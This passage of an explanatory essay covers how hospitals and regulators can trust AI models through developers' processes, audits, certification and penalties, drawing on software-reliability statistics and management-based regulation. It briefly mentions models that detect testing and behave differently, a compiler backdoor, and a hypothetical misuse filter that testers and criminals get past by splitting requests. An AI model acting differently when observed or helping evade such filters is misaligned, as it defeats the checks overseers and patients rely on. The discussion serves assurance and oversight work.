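# Trusting AI systems through trust in their developers: process controls, audits and penalties

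## What it means to trust an AI system because of who made it

Organisational trust in an AI system is confidence in the system based on confidence in the organisation that made it. Nobody can yet show by technical means that a large AI system is free of serious flaws, so regulators and customers look to the developer, the organisation that trains a model and controls its release. They can require the developer to follow certain processes, send outsiders to check that it does, certify it if it passes and punish it if it fails or lies. The food and aviation industries have relied on such arrangements for decades, but people disagree about how well they would work for AI.

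Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let its doctors use a model that suggests diagnoses and treatments. The developer runs the model on its own servers and will not disclose how it was trained. It gives the hospital a certificate that its management procedures meet a recognised standard, a summary of an outside audit, and a contract in which it accepts some liability if things go wrong. None of these documents describes what the model will suggest for the next patient.

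Many hospitals are in roughly this position. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 77% used generative AI in 2025. Of those, 85% used models from third parties other than the supplier of their patient-record software. Over half of all hospitals used some form of AI to support clinical decisions.

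Hospitals run some checks themselves. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models. Fewer looked for bias (56.9%) or kept monitoring after installation (58.1%). A systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, found that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern AI themselves. They rely on assurances from the developer, or from someone who has examined the developer, for whatever they cannot check.

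Diners face an everyday version of this problem because they rarely see the kitchen. The main terms of the subject all have counterparts in a restaurant.

| Term | Meaning | In a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational trust | Confidence in a system that rests on confidence in the organisation that made it | A diner orders the chicken because the owner has a good name |
| Technical verification | Establishing by testing, analysis or proof that the system itself has a stated property | A laboratory tests the chicken for salmonella |
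| Process evidence | Evidence about how people built, tested and approved a system | The log of fridge temperatures |
| Product evidence | Evidence from examining or using the system itself | The laboratory's result |
| Quality assurance | An organisation's own planned checks on its work; the documented procedures and responsibilities behind them are its quality management system | The head cook checks every fridge twice a day and signs the log |
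| Compliance audit | A systematic check, based on evidence, of whether an organisation does what a law, a standard or its own policy requires | An inspector compares the log with the fridges and the hygiene rules |
| Certification | A formal statement by a third party that an organisation or product meets a standard | An inspection company issues a hygiene certificate for the window |
| Accreditation | Official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent | A national body examines the inspection company and approves it |
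| Penalty | A loss that an authority or court imposes for breaking a rule or lying about it | The council fines an owner who forged the log |

Evidence that an organisation manages AI well is easily mistaken for evidence that a particular AI product works well. In 2026 the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects US hospitals against quality standards, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the scheme assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and staff training, and does not certify any individual AI product. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the New Jersey network that was first to earn the certificate, likewise describes it to patients as a review of how the network manages AI. A patient who hears of the certificate learns something about the hospital but nothing directly about the model that helps to read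 the scan, and so depends on the hospital much as the hospital depends on the developer.

### From rules to a sound system

Anyone who relies on the folder is arguing, usually without saying so, that because there are rules, the developer has set up processes to carry them out; because it has the processes, its staff follow them, even in the week before a launch; and because the staff follow them, the resulting model is sound. The rules may be a law, a standard, or the developer's own safety framework, which is its published account of which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached.

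A quality management system should turn the developer's rules into processes, so that an instruction such as "test for dangerous capabilities" becomes a procedure with a date and a person responsible for it. Certification gives outsiders a short statement that such a system is in place. Auditors check whether people followed the processes by comparing the documents with what was done. Penalties give people a reason not to skip a procedure or fake a record. Accreditation gives outsiders a reason to believe the auditor or certifier, but adds nothing to the argument about the developer.

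The remaining step is to infer from the developer's careful conduct that the system is sound, and no mechanism is dedicated to supporting that inference. It rests on evidence about the system itself, how the developer's earlier models turned out, and a general belief that careful work produces good products.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital is 90% sure that the developer's processes match the rules and 90% sure that staff follow the processes. It also thinks that a developer whose staff do everything right has a 60% chance of producing a model without serious flaws. Multiplying the three gives about 49%, plus whatever chance there is that careless work turns out well. If perfect audits and ruinous fines raised the first two figures to 100%, the hospital's confidence in the model would rise to only 60%. Better ways of building and testing models could raise it further, but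 more auditing of the same rules could not.

The hospital would not need this argument if someone could check the model directly, but direct checking is difficult even for ordinary software. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack on a compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered the compiler so that it added a secret password to the login program. A second alteration made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Both changes could then be deleted from the written code and the back door would survive, so reading the code would not reveal it. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

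Neural networks are also hard to check because nobody wrote down their behaviour. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and engineers cannot simply look at those numbers to find the rule the network will use to answer a given question. Nor can they prove mathematically that a network "gives safe medical advice", because no one has an exact statement of what that means. Engineers can test the network, but a general model accepts a practically endless range of inputs, and ruling out rare failures soon takes more tests than anyone can run. In their chapter on trust in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) add that some behaviours stay hidden until someone tries a novel input or retrains the model for a special purpose. They also note that red teams, testers who play the part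 of an attacker, can show that a safety claim is false, but their failure to do so does not show that it is true.

### Trust in the system and trust in its maker

One response is to stop talking about trusting the model. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relation between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. AI is a set of techniques for developing software, so it is not a peer and makes no promises. Bryson, a computer scientist, also rejects the excuse that AI is too complex for accountability. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though the brains of the people inside them are more inscrutable than any machine. Developers should likewise log each change to the code and its author, record which data and software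 they used, test before release and monitor afterwards. If damage occurs, they should be liable unless they can prove this diligence. Liability has to fall on people and companies rather than on an AI with legal personhood, which Bryson calls "the ultimate shell company", because deterrence works through the fear of losing money, liberty or standing, and nobody knows how to build a machine that such a fear would move.

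Putting the burden of proof on the developer is the most useful part of this proposal because it gives a company a selfish reason to keep good records. But Bryson also holds that people can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, and only that task. That claim suits a narrow system, such as one that keeps a car in its lane, far better than a general model that doctors may ask about anything. Liability also arises after the harm, but the hospital has to decide beforehand. The prospect of a lawsuit helps the hospital only if it has already changed how the developer works.

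Manzini and colleagues argue that a person can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or checked it. They take seriously the objection of philosophers who distinguish trust from mere reliance. For these philosophers, relying on something means predicting its behaviour from past performance, while trusting someone means expecting good motives or a kept commitment, which a machine cannot have. Manzini and colleagues also separate trust in an assistant from trust in its developer, and competence trust (it can do the job) from alignment trust (it has the right motives and commitments towards the user).

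Two of their examples show that a developer's good intentions or good engineering alone can't make a system trustworthy. A medical assistant that learned from an internet forum where laypeople swap advice may give patients unsafe answers, even though its developer meant well. An assistant that books holidays may work exactly as designed, but the design may favour airlines and hotels that paid for access over the traveller's interests.

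Certificates and audit reports mainly cover competence, so a problem with a developer's motives is harder for a buyer to detect. Manzini and colleagues contrast developers with doctors, who broadly share a goal with their patients and work within long-standing professional norms. Developers have commercial aims that may compete with the user's interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes narrowing this difference by giving developers fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes to a beneficiary. It argues that because users come to depend on systems the developer controls, the developer owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Such duties address motive directly, but someone would still have to detect breaches.

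Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that the more a buyer can confirm, the less it has to take on faith. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by 59 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, they observe that people who board an aeroplane trust its manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of the company's publicity about safety. AI companies, by contrast, had mostly published ethical principles, which are not binding and which outsiders cannot check against what the companies do.

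As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to turn out false and open to evidence for or against them. Of the typical promises they list, an auditor with access to the records could check a promise to follow stated rules on data use, but nobody could check a promise to act in line with society's interests, because it is too vague. This standard is looser than technical verification, because a claim may concern the developer's process and the evidence may only make it more probable.

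Outside auditors are central to the scheme because they ease the problem of secrecy. A developer may have good reason to withhold trade secrets, personal data and details that criminals could misuse. An auditor can examine this material in confidence and report whether the developer's claim is true. The auditor might be a body with government power to punish, a set of agencies within government, or a private expert organisation. A developer might also audit itself and publish some of the results. Brundage and colleagues think developers would benefit too, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are neglecting safety is under pressure to do the same.

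*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version published in *Science*, adds that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. Trust in an object depends on competence and reliability, while trust in people also depends on motives and integrity, and Avin and colleagues concede that their mechanisms mostly cannot address motives. Auditors cannot inspect motives directly, but they can look for some evidence of them, such as payments from hotels. A harder problem is that, without a regulator, the developer chooses which claims to make. It could keep every checkable promise and stay silent about the risk that matters most to the hospital. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments and standards bodies have to align developers' incentives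 with the public interest.

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most members of the public are subject to AI, often without noticing, rather than choosing to adopt it. These people will never read a claim or an audit report. They lack the expertise to judge a system and the means to refuse it, so their distrust creates no market pressure. They can still trust or distrust the whole arrangement that governs AI. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards say that such an arrangement needs a shared language for what counts as trustworthy, norms upheld by visible punishments, and officials with the power to enforce them. They warn against confusing this institutional trust with trust in the companies that make or use AI. They consider a company's internal documents and ethics board necessary but too weak a guarantee, because the company controls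 them.

They propose that telling the public how a model works would erode trust, because it implies that individuals ought to judge the model for themselves. People instead need to know that someone with the right skills can examine the system and has the authority to act on the findings. Developers should therefore write their documentation for auditors, and rulings on particular systems should accumulate like case law.

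Knowles and Richards base their point about explanations on theory and report no experiment that tests it. Their account also fits the patient better than the hospital, which chooses its supplier and can question it before signing a contract. A deeper worry is that gaining public trust does not ensure that models are sound. Knowles and Richards reply that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to deserve it, which is plausible where inspectors can find the flaws that matter. A regulator that audits developers, fines those who break the rules and publicises its work could convince the public that developers comply, but whether they also produce sound models depends on what the rules require and how much anyone can learn by testing.

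## What testing can show and what the developer's record can add

Safety engineers faced a version of the hospital's problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out, and they can make it thicker than necessary as a safety margin. Software fails instead because of design mistakes, and only when a particular combination of inputs triggers one. Engineers can't add a similar margin to a program, and a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one.

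Engineers can still run a program many times and count the failures, but the most critical systems would need far too many runs. Civil aviation usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not an extravagant demand. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

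The committee behind the aviation software standard DO-178 looked for a way to estimate how likely errors were to remain after checking. It concluded that no available method gave results it could trust at the level required, so the standard sets no failure rate for software and instead prescribes good practice and documentation. Aviation came to rely on this process evidence because it could not get the product evidence it wanted. Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, thought process evidence was insufficient and set out to calculate how strong a claim each kind of evidence can support.

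### What a run without failures supports

If a system fails with the same small probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect run. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, we get np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

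A thousand trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. To lower that limit to one catastrophic failure in a billion uses, a tester needs three billion trials without one. Better statistical methods barely change this. Ladkin (2005) calls it a hard mathematical limit that nobody can get past by testing "smarter".

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with a favourable opinion. In one of their examples, the observer sees 1,000 hours without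 failure and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million. The observer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing would take. If a flight-control system may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, testers running a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 16 days.

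An AI model that answers questions is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, because a developer can put questions to thousands of copies at once. Asking three billion questions would be expensive but conceivable. Judging the answers is harder, because a doctor who spent one minute on each would need 25,000 working years. A second AI model could judge them instead, but if it wrongly flagged one answer in a million, doctors would still have 3,000 alarms to examine. Worse, if it never recognised some kind of dangerous advice, three billion clean results would provide no evidence about whether the first model gives that kind of advice.

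Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noticed the same shift in ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made long tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt was about the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether an output is correct.

Ordinary AI benchmarks are far smaller than this. A model that passes a safety test of 1,000 questions and then answers ten million questions a day could give 30,000 harmful answers daily and still be within the 0.3% limit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this multiplication to language models and finds that models with similar scores on a shallow benchmark may differ by a factor of ten or more in how many failures to expect in use.

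### Debugging and good practice

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the program should improve during testing. Littlewood and Strigini tracked this improvement in a command and control system. After every tenth failure and repair, they estimated the mean time to the next failure and compared it with the total testing time so far. Four of their ten rows show the pattern (times are in units of running time).

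| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

From the first row to the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold, but reliability grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so testers remove them first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each one takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

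Butler and Finelli checked whether statistical models of how software becomes more reliable as faults are fixed could replace some of the testing. They extended the trends for six programs to the reliability needed for a flight-control system. On its trend, one program would reach that level only after 23 faults were removed, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

If testing cannot show whether a product meets its target, the developer's methods might. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a statistical question too. Suppose a developer has used the same method on n earlier products and every one met its target. An observer with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that chance is 6/7, or about 86%, so even this good record leaves a one in seven chance of failure.

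Even this figure is too generous for most developers, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters and that the old ones are known to have met their targets. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, nobody knows whether the old products met it until they have been in use for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good method supports only modest claims about a product. Adding a long test without failures helps, but not enough to show that a product meets the highest targets.

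### How a certificate changes the odds

Modest evidence still has some value, which Bayes's rule can be used to calculate. The hospital can express its doubt as odds, the chance that the model has a serious flaw divided by the chance that it does not. When the model or its developer passes a check, the hospital multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of flawed systems that pass the check divided by the share of sound systems that pass. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the check is worthless. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more a pass should reassure the hospital.

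The figures in this example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, the hospital puts the chance of a serious flaw at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The developer holds a certificate for its processes. The developers of 90% of sound systems and 60% of flawed ones hold such a certificate, since careful procedures do not prevent every flaw. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60/0.90, or two thirds, which lowers the odds to 0.167 and the chance of a flaw to about 14%.

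Next the model passes a separate product test, which 95% of sound systems pass but only 20% of flawed ones do. Dividing 20% by 95% gives a ratio of about 0.21. Multiplying the odds that the model is flawed by this ratio lowers them to 0.035, a chance of about 3.4%. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 such systems, 800 sound and 200 flawed.

| What the system has passed | Sound systems left | Flawed systems left | Chance of a flaw |
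|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Certification only | 720 | 120 | 14.3% |
| Product test only | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Both, with unrelated misses | 684 | 24 | 3.4% |
| Both, with a shared blind spot | 684 | 40 | 5.5% |

The 3.4% figure assumes that the two checks miss flaws independently. Suppose instead that the certifier and the tester learned from the same manual and overlook the same things, so that every flawed system that passes the test also passes certification. Each check is as good on its own as before, but together they let through 40 flawed systems instead of 24, and the chance that a system passing both is flawed rises to 5.5%. That is slightly worse than after the test alone, because certification now rejects some sound systems but no additional flawed ones.

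Programmers who work separately often share blind spots. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who gave 27 versions of the same program a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying the miss rates of several layers of defence gives the correct combined rate only if the layers fail independently. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a developer that promises to detect new kinds of cyberattack, revise its safety argument and take the model offline, each within a few days. All three promises may depend on the same team, budget and research, so a staff shortage could break them all at once.

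Littlewood (2007) showed in a lecture, *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, that with one plausible set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence in a system from 99.6% to 66.8%. A long run without failures can mean that the system is excellent or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, cannot recognise a failure. An observer who suspects the oracle may also doubt the rest of the developer's work. Littlewood was unsure how often confidence falls in this way in practice, and he also found beliefs under which a second line of argument raised confidence by a respectable amount.

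The hospital's main problem is that it has no measured figures for the table. To get them, someone would have to follow many certified and uncertified systems and record which turned out to have serious flaws. Without such records, a certifier can say that its certificate is some evidence that a system has no serious flaws, but not how strong that evidence is.

### The probability of perfection

Aviation relies on process evidence whose link to reliability is unclear. Under an earlier version of the standard, software had to meet 57 objectives for a target failure rate of one in 100,000, 65 for one in ten million, and 66 for one in a billion. It is hard to see how one extra objective could make software a hundred times more reliable.

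Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, takes up an idea he credits to Littlewood, that extra verification work makes engineers more confident that a program contains no dangerous fault at all, rather than lowering its failure rate by a calculable amount. A program is "perfect" in this sense if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs, even if it has harmless faults.

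Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put this into a formula. Let F be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and let q be the probability that it fails on any one use if it does have one. Then

chance of n uses without failure = F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ.

As n grows, the term containing q shrinks towards zero, but F stays the same. An engineer who is 99% sure that the software has no dangerous fault can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of uses.

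A system with a low failure rate can still be likely to fail over a long life. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, imagine a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years. If a critical system fails once in ten million flights, it has a 70% chance of never failing in that time. If it fails once in a million flights, the chance is under 3%. But if we are 90% confident that the system has no fault that could cause such a failure, its chance of never failing is at least 90%. Confidence that a system has no faults matters much less for a reactor's safety system, which may have to act only 60 times in its life. Even if it fails once in every thousand uses, it has a 94% chance of never failing.

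Certifiers also want some protection in case a fault exists after all. According to Rushby and colleagues, early use can provide it. About a thousand test flights are too few to justify confidence in an aircraft type for its whole life, but they may be enough for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they justify confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. Rushby and colleagues offered this as an explanation of how aviation certification already works, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it believable.

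The theory shows how useful a belief in a program's perfection would be, but someone still has to justify that belief. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible only for a very simple program that experts have checked thoroughly, or for one narrow kind of failure that a mathematical proof rules out. They want statistics on how often a given method has left no dangerous faults, but found that industry was not collecting them. They also insist on realistic tests for even the most carefully made systems. A single realistic test could have exposed the guidance fault that was certain to destroy the Ariane 5 rocket's mission.

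Regulators of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant relied partly on evidence about how its software was produced. The main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code and was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the quality of the production process, together with testing and analysis of the code, justified that figure. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler backup system could be credited with more reliability than planners had assumed. Later tests under realistic conditions supported the weaker figure. Confidence in good development work was justified in this case, but the claim was a million times weaker than the one made for aircraft software, and the plant had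 an independent backup.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex safety system with a backup simple enough that its designers might have got it completely right. They prove that if either system can bring a plant to safety, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most the complex system's probability of failure multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. They do not extend the claim of perfection to the complex system. They add that someone who knows how a developer works may learn something about its products on average, but generally nothing about what the process contributed to a particular product.

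Later work found it even harder to justify believing that a system is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, report that on the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection, since a minute failure rate would explain the run just as well. They suggest settling for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that nobody would expect a failure in the system's lifetime.

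Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, asked what a developer's earlier products can add. Many products with a fair amount of use each gave stronger evidence than a few with very long use. The most useful results in their examples came from a record of 50 similar products, though they admit few companies could show such a record. To count as similar, products should come from one product line and have the same team, the same methods, and budgets and deadlines set in the same way.

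Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described respected colleagues who regard putting probabilities on design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-deception. Others had concluded from the 1993 paper that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, aviation was right to certify software without trying to. Littlewood and Strigini answered that engineers who disagree about which practices give better assurance are already disagreeing about probabilities, and should do so openly.

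They thought that their main message still held 20 years later. They denied having set any universal numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and what people know about similar systems. If they wrote the paper again, they would say more about confidence and treat good practice as evidence of perfection rather than of a particular failure rate. They were disappointed that hardly anyone had used two decades of experience to find out which practices work. Users of a leading industrial safety standard still could not agree on what following it implied about the product. They warned against a retreat into "compliance-based schemes in which little incentive exists for the learning" that progress requires. That warning applies directly to AI certification. If a scheme records who complied but not whose models later failed, its records cannot show whether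 compliance makes failure less likely.

### Which assumptions fail for AI models

All these calculations assume conditions that a protection system in a reactor roughly meets and a general AI model does not.

The 3/n rule assumes stable use, with the same failure probability in every trial and afterwards. Butler and Finelli warn that if this probability changes over time, the testing problem becomes even harder. The inputs that reach a reactor's safety system depend on physics, but people keep finding new things to ask a general model. Some search for inputs that make it fail, and when they publish one, a failure that was rare in the tests can quickly become common. Developers also revise their models, and one version's record does not establish the reliability of the next. The stepwise method that Rushby and colleagues describe for aircraft would suit a model that a developer released to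 a few users at first and left unchanged while the record grew. A developer that opens a new model to millions of people on the first day gives up the protection of a gradual release.

The tests must also resemble real use, with each kind of input appearing about as often as it will in practice. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Testing a medical model on thousands of tidy examination questions does not show how well it will handle the abbreviations, missing results and contradictory notes of a night shift. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

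Finally, someone must be able to define failure, which is possible for narrow tasks. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes a family of small neural networks that help drones avoid other aircraft. Researchers can state exact rules linking these networks' inputs to their outputs and formally check whether the networks follow them, but no such rules exist for medical advice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counted failures under three increasingly broad definitions: harmful answers alone, those plus any answer where the model should have refused, and both plus gibberish. The size of the gap between models changed with the definition. A definition matters even more for a claim that a system has no faults than for a failure rate, because a developer cannot show the absence of faults that nobody has described.

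The developer's record is also weaker evidence, because successive AI models often differ in size, training data and method. They are far from the uniform product line that Zhao and colleagues have in mind, and no developer has 50 comparable general models with long records of use. The hospital may reasonably prefer a developer whose earlier models served it well, but the 86% from the five-successes calculation is optimistic for such a record.

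*Safe AI* (2022) nevertheless suggests estimating a probability of perfection for AI systems, based on extreme scrutiny of their development and code. This makes most sense for the ordinary software around a model. A hospital could, for instance, install a short program that blocks any prescription above a fixed maximum dose. If the model proposes a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 prescriptions and the hospital is 99% sure that the blocking program has no fault, then by Littlewood and Rushby's rule an overdose would get through at most once in 100,000 prescriptions. British nuclear regulators reasoned similarly when they refused to assume that any safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which forced designers to add separate safeguards. The blocking program works because someone can write down a maximum dose, but it does nothing about a missed tumour or a plausible but wrong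 diagnosis.

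## Quality management inside the developer

In some industries where regulators could not write an exact rule for a safe result, they have told companies to study their own risks, write their own rules and follow them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this approach with two more familiar ones. To make meat safer, a government could specify the equipment every plant must install (technology-based regulation) or limit the amount of Salmonella in the finished meat (performance-based regulation). Under management-based regulation, the government would instead require each plant to work out where contamination might enter, control those points and keep records.

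Rules that specify equipment work well when the firms in an industry operate in similar ways and rarely change their methods, while limits on results work well when inspectors can measure those results easily. Where firms vary and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for regulating management, because firms know their own operations better than inspectors do. For example, one American rule on chemical safety covered more than 25,000 very different facilities, and no laboratory test could show whether any of them was handling its chemicals safely.

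Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI meets both conditions. AI tools do very different jobs, developers revise them often, and outsiders struggle to define every harmful output, let alone monitor it. Fixed rules can also fail. If a law bans the use of racial data, a model may still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may make it harder for the developer to find out. Coglianese and Crum want developers to document what a tool is for and how it might fail, test it by attacking it, monitor it in use and open their records to regulators or auditors. They would make these requirements stricter for tools that could do more harm and for those with a bad record. They would keep fixed tests for narrow tasks, so that AI-assisted brakes undergo the same test as any other brakes.

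Frontier AI (the most capable general models) fits the theory less well. Only a handful of companies train such models, and they use broadly similar methods. But those methods change quickly, which Coglianese and Lazer count as a form of variety, and the results are very hard to measure. The small number of companies even helps, because a regulator could examine every developer's plan before approving it. Canada did this for fish processors when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, but the American regulator had too few staff to do the same.

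A more serious difficulty is that the theory relies on firms knowing how to control their risks. A meat plant knows that enough heat kills Salmonella, so it can set a minimum temperature and check it with a thermometer. An AI developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, but it has no comparable limit that would prevent bad medical advice. Coglianese and Lazer warn that where government can't prescribe a technique or measure a result, it may also struggle to recognise good management.

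### Why a company might prefer not to look

Firms also need a reason to plan honestly. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice as a two-stage decision. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it brings in. Let P₁ be the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ the expected penalty for planning and then not acting. Once it has a plan, the firm will carry it out if M > −P₂. It will make a plan only if its expected payoff from planning, minus C, is greater than −P₁.

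Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth up to $100,000 to the firm, even without a regulator. Now suppose a regulator will force the firm to carry out any useful measures it finds, and there is also a 10% chance of finding one that costs $2 million. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so a firm that faces no penalty for failing to plan will choose not to plan.

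If a thorough test might oblige an AI developer to delay a launch, a rule that requires it to act on bad results but doesn't require thorough tests gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most industries regulators have to enforce both making the plans and carrying them out, and that they need enough expertise to judge whether the planning was serious.

### One release decision from start to finish

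Suppose a developer wants to stop criminals from using its new model to break into hospital networks and hold patient records to ransom. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps are typical of safety frameworks.

The developer begins by setting a threshold. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least five of 20 simulated networks without expert help. The developer records the dated, approved rule and the reasons for choosing five. The rule becomes a formality if the developer sets the number so high that no planned model will reach it. A vague threshold, such as "significantly assists attackers", is no better, because staff can decide what it means after seeing the results.

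The evaluation team then gives the model one attempt at each network, and the model breaks into three. An engineer repeats the test with better hacking tools and ten attempts per network, as a patient criminal might, and the model breaks into eight. A useful test report gives both results, the tools, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model. A team under pressure to pass the model could stop after the first run, or test an early version and let training continue afterwards.

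Since eight is more than five, the developer adds a filter that refuses requests for help with break-ins. The record should link the filter to the test result and show how well it works. Suppose testers get past it in 2% of their attempts. At that rate, a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting past it at least once. This step becomes a formality when the team picks a safeguard it already has and tests it only against the attacks it was built to stop.

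A named executive now decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs an approval. The approval should list the evidence the executive saw and any objections from staff. The company may have announced a launch date by then, and an executive whose bonus depends on the launch has little reason to refuse. If no one has ever delayed a release at this step, the signature may be a formality, although a developer that catches every problem earlier would have the same record.

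Staff file the approval with the threshold, the test report and the evidence on the filter, so that someone who was not involved can reconstruct the decision. The file is much less useful if they assemble it after the launch, because they can then easily make a hurried decision look orderly. Timestamps that nobody can alter are a simple protection against this.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model. It logs suspicious requests, the alerts they trigger and how staff respond to each one. If the system raises 5,000 alerts a day and two people read them, the logs may be complete while staff miss most attacks.

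Three months later a hospital reports a break-in, and investigators find that the criminals had divided the job into requests that each looked harmless. American food rules are a good model for the response. A plant that exceeds one of its limits must find and remove the cause, confirm that the process is back under control, prevent a recurrence and keep affected products off the market. Similarly, the AI developer would restrict access, repair the filter, test it against divided requests and add such requests to the evaluation of its next model. Its correction report should show each of these actions. Correction is only a formality if the company reminds staff of the procedure and closes the case without changing the filter.

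None of these records would reveal a danger that the developer left out of its framework. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing hazards that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially hazards that are expensive to fix. The main reason to let a firm write its own plan is that only its own experts can find some hazards, but those are the easiest for it to hide.

### What the main instruments require

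Four main instruments ask developers for some version of these steps.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Who decides what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | Written procedures covering design, testing, data, risk, monitoring, incidents, records and responsibilities | The provider, within the Act's requirements |
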